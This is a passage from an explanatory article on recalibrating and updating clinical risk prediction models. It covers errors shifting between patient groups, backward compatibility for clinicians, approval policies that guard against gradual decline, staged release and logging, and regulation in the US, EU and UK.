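In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues put more emphasis on the harm of leaving a model uncorrected. They advise investigators to consider recalibrating whenever it could meaningfully improve decisions, even if the model is already better than treating everyone or no one. The case of the New York models supports this advice. Mortality had halved for many reasons at once, and doctors who waited for a full explanation would have kept using predictions about double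 the actual risk.

Jenkins and colleagues go further and propose making updating a continuous service. They argue that a model that changes only after someone notices a problem is always behind. They would use each new patient's data first to test the model and then to help update it. Since no version would last long enough for a separate validation study, researchers would validate the updating system as a whole.

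With continuous updating, a patient whose health has not changed could get a different risk estimate from one day to the next. Few hospitals have the data systems or staff to update a model this way, and comparing hospitals' death rates may require a formula that stays the same for everyone.

The two positions partly overlap. Swaminathan's team accept recalibration once someone has considered the cause, even if they can explain it only in part. Tanner's team favour regular updates but warn against automating them too fully, because clinicians may know about a change before it shows in the data.

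How much the cause of a shift matters depends on what the predictions are for. A hospital forecasting how many beds it will need can recalibrate first and investigate later, because it needs an accurate total. A vaccination service can't safely do that, since it relies on each person's predicted risk being right.

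## Checks before and after an updated model is released

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still do harm. It can shift errors to patients whose outcomes the old model predicted well, or mislead clinicians who have learned when to trust the old version. A long series of updates can also leave a model worse than the original, even if each update passed its test.

### Errors that move to other patients

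Hospitals sometimes update a model by adding a kind of data that only some patients have. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, using records of 78,475 emergency department visits. They compared two models that predict, three hours after arrival, which patients will need a hospital bed. They fitted both to the same patients, but only one used laboratory results, which were available for 83% of visits. Each model then flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk.

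| | Without laboratory results | With laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.767 | 0.802 |
| Share of all admitted patients flagged | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Share flagged, admitted patients with results | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| Share flagged, admitted patients without results | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, patients without results | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The second model looks better than the first by the usual measures, and it is better calibrated for patients without results. But in a typical test set, it flagged only 38 of the 889 admitted patients without results, compared with 167 for the first model. This was mainly because it had learned that untested patients are usually less ill, so it lowered their scores as a group. It was no better at identifying which of them were seriously ill.

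Records from a second hospital gave almost the same result, with 4.9% of these patients flagged instead of 22.6%. The team wrote down its hypotheses before training any model on those records, so the finding is unlikely to be due to chance.

Whether the change is harmful depends on what the list is for. For every admitted patient without results who dropped off the list, about three with results joined it. But if staff use the list to decide whom to examine next, they probably need less help with patients who have already had blood tests. The study used past records, so nobody acted on either list.

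Giving untested patients the same share of the list as before solved most of the problem. The list then included 18.7% of the admitted patients without results and 38.1% of all admitted patients. At the first hospital, however, it still included only 11.7% of the Black patients without results, compared with 14.2% for the model without laboratory data.

A vaccination service could run into the same problem by adding blood tests to its model. People who rarely see a doctor have few test results, and they may also be the ones who missed the vaccine.

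### Clinicians' expectations of the old model

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented example of a doctor whose model predicts readmission correctly for 95% of patients. She learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes about elderly patients, and she has no way of knowing this.

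In a game designed to test the idea, online workers judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from a model that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also get the right answer without the model, but earned nothing for it. Always accepting the advice earned nothing on average, so to make money, workers had to learn which objects the model got wrong, such as blue squares.

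Halfway through the experiment, an update raised the model's accuracy to 85%. Workers who received it did better than those who had no update if it only removed mistakes, but worse if it introduced mistakes on objects that the old version had judged correctly. The right answers were random, so the workers had no expertise of their own to use. The effect may be smaller in a clinic, where a doctor can examine the patient.

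Many clinical models rank patients instead of giving yes-or-no advice. For these, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a measure based on pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not:

compatibility = pairs that both models rank correctly / pairs that the old model ranks correctly

A compatibility of 1 means that the new model correctly ranks every pair that the old model did. If the new model's AUROC (A₂) is at least as high as the old model's (A₁), the lowest possible compatibility is (A₁ + A₂ − 1) / A₁. For example, if the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.85, compatibility could be as low as 0.81, so the new model could reverse nearly a fifth of the pairs that the old one ranked correctly.

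Ötles and colleagues tested the measure on 8,577 intensive-care patients, using each patient's first 48 hours to predict death in hospital. They trained the old model on data from 1,000 patients and the updates on data from 5,000, and repeated the process 40 times. Ordinary updates had an average compatibility of 0.947. Adding a penalty for reversed pairs during training raised it to 0.966, so the new model reversed 34 of every 1,000 pairs that the old model had ranked correctly, instead of 53. With the penalty, the AUROC was 0.009 lower. This difference could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a loss of up to 0.030.

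No clinicians took part, and Ötles and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much compatibility is enough. An update that copies the old model scores 1 even though it corrects nothing. The penalty also gave only partial protection when Siddappa and colleagues tried it in the emergency department, raising the share of admitted patients without laboratory results on the list from 4.2% to 11.3%, still well below 18.8%.

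High average scores can also hide the retraining trap. In the version of the vaccination campaign with 95% coverage and 95% effectiveness, the refitted model ranks the high-risk group below the middle group. This places 500 unvaccinated people with a 5% risk below people with a 1% risk. Yet on data from after the campaign, the refitted model's AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the original model, and its compatibility is 0.94, about the same as for the ordinary updates in intensive care.

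### A decline through approved changes

Drug regulators are familiar with a similar problem from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, quality can fall a little each time, which statisticians call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for updates to medical software.

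One study judged models by sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates together lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

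In a second simulation, the proposed models first improved and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version under each policy.

| Approve an update if it is | Steady decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Never (keep the first version) | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Acceptable compared with the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
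| Acceptable compared with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Acceptable compared with every approved version, with a limit on expected bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| The same, with more allowance after proven improvements | 0.777 | 0.799 |
| Always | Not shown | 0.711 |

Comparing each update only with the latest version led to about nine approvals during the steady decline and a seven-point loss of sensitivity. Comparing only with the first version prevented most of that loss, but in the second simulation it allowed updates that were worse than the version already in use. The two strictest policies did well in both simulations.

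The strict policies delay good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, sensitivity over the whole period averaged 0.75 under the first strict policy and 0.79 under automatic approval, though it ended at about 0.80 under both.

The more serious weakness is that these policies depend on the better of two models staying better. In a simulation where the ranking of models changed over time, the strict policy approved bad updates that happened to look good during testing. Its average sensitivity was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up, describes a search for policies that still limit errors when the population shifts.

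A refitted model predicts cases better than the original in the winter after a vaccination campaign, but it can be more dangerous than the original once protection wanes. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval of the updates in between. A vaccination service would probably also need a review after each major campaign.

### Releasing an update in stages

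The steps below are mostly recommendations. Some systems already include several of them, but that does not show that they prevent harm.

Before testing an update, the developers should write down its intended use and the quantity it predicts. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that makes this compulsory. Clinicians can't see a model's results until the model has a label giving its version, intended use, eligible patients, calibration, known failures, performance by subgroup and the date of its last check. For the vaccination model, the label might read "risk of severe disease this winter without vaccination, for allocating first doses". A model refitted after the campaign predicts something else, so it would need a different label.

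The next step is to test the old and new models on the most recent data, overall and by subgroup. For the vaccination model, the most important subgroup is people who are still unvaccinated. After the original campaign, the refitted model looks well calibrated overall, but it predicts only 14 cases among the 1,000 unvaccinated high-risk people, when 50 occur.

One useful check is to list everyone whose invitation would change under the new model, which the service can do without outcome data. With the 2% threshold from the worked example, the whole high-risk group would lose their invitations, and a nurse could see that something was wrong before winter began.

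The new model can then run silently beside the old one, making predictions that staff do not see. This tests it on live data, with the delays and missing values that may not appear in past records, without affecting anyone's care. But the old model's predictions can still affect care, and therefore the test results. In a silent test after the vaccination campaign, the refitted model would seem better calibrated because the old model had directed vaccine to the right people. A silent test also can't show how staff will respond to the new scores.

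The service should set limits for accepting and withdrawing the model before it sees the results. If 50 cases are expected among unvaccinated high-risk people, the observed number could range from about 36 to 64 by chance alone. Limits of 0.9 and 1.1 on the observed-to-expected ratio would therefore often reject a correct model. Limits of 0.7 and 1.3 would be more realistic and would still exclude the refitted model, whose ratio in this group is 3.6. In the imaging platform, a model that breaches the limits goes back to silent testing, and the old version is restored if the problem remains.

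A staged release limits the damage from any problems these tests miss. The vaccination service could give the new model to a random fifth of general practices and, within a few weeks, compare their invitations and vaccine uptake with those of the other practices. Differences in severe illness would take at least a winter to emerge and might be too small to detect. The service could also measure feedback by comparing the new model's practices with those still using the old one.

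Keeping the old version allows a service to withdraw the updated model, but only if the old one still runs. If a laboratory has changed its units or a hospital its diagnosis codes, the old model may no longer receive the inputs it was built to use. The vaccination service also has reason to keep the original model because it still gives better estimates of people's risk without vaccination.

Finally, the service should log which model version produced each prediction and what people did in response. Noori and colleagues developed MedLog, a logging system that creates a record each time someone uses a model. Each record has nine fields, including the model version, the user, the inputs, the outputs and, where possible, the outcome and any feedback. For vaccination, the essential entries are the score, the model version, the date of any letter or call, and the date of each dose.

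There is some evidence that such records help staff find problems. At the intensive care unit in Bern, the records showed that 16.5% of alarms came within an hour of admission, when doctors were already attending to the patient. These early alarms were about as common among patients who remained stable as among those who later deteriorated, so the unit stopped sending them.

The records also revealed a fault that staff could not have seen at the bedside. The predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory test became older, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. As in the emergency department study, the model underestimated risk when patients lacked recent tests. The pilots show that logs can reveal such faults, but they don't show that patients did better as a result.

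### What regulators require

Until recently, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only locked models, and developers needed a new review for each significant update. In 2019 it proposed approving planned changes in advance, along with a procedure for checking them. Feng, Emerson and Simon ran their simulations because the proposal did not specify what that procedure should be.

The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. A plan describes the changes a company intends to make to its device, how it will test and release them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in routine use, including how to detect drift.

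The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, although this duty has not yet taken effect. If a system continues to learn after release, the Act also requires its developer to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. A locked model that a team refits by hand each year might not count as a system that continues to learn, but it is just as prone to the retraining trap.

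In June 2025, Great Britain introduced stricter rules on monitoring medical devices after their release. These rules help only if developers know they apply. Future Medicine's *Predictive Health Models* (2025) reports an analysis by researchers in Birmingham, England, who found that many developers do not realise their software counts as a medical device.

It is not always clear whether a vaccination tool counts as a medical device, because the definition depends on the software's intended purpose. A calculator that estimates a patient's risk of severe illness for a doctor probably qualifies, while a list of people who are overdue for a vaccine probably doesn't. A risk score used only to choose who gets a letter falls somewhere in between. A health service therefore can't assume that a regulator has checked such a score, or that anyone outside the service will notice if it drifts.

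### How often hospitals check their models

There is little direct evidence on how often hospitals monitor or update their models. The Birmingham researchers say that most predictive models are rarely re-evaluated, so a decline in performance may go unnoticed. Otokiti's *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* is a 2023 plan for a review of about 7,800 articles to measure how often published models come with a recommendation to update them. It contains no results, and even a completed review would not show how often hospitals update their models.

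Developers differ in when they update their models. According to Ötles and colleagues, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York updates its prostate cancer models every year, while Epic updated its sepsis model after reports of poor performance.

Some researchers want hospitals to set up quality-improvement units for AI. Clinicians, statisticians and computing staff would share responsibility for monitoring models and deciding when to change them, as quality-improvement teams do for other parts of care. This is a sensible way to bring together people who know about a new treatment or test kit and people who can calculate its effect on a model, but it has not been tested.

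Funding is another obstacle to monitoring. Joseph Alderman, senior author on the Birmingham analysis, told Future Medicine that many models are free to use, and that this may have to change so that researchers can afford to monitor them. A health service that develops its own vaccination model has no sales revenue, so it would have to pay for monitoring from its vaccination budget. Alderman also warned that excessive regulation could prevent people from building better models.
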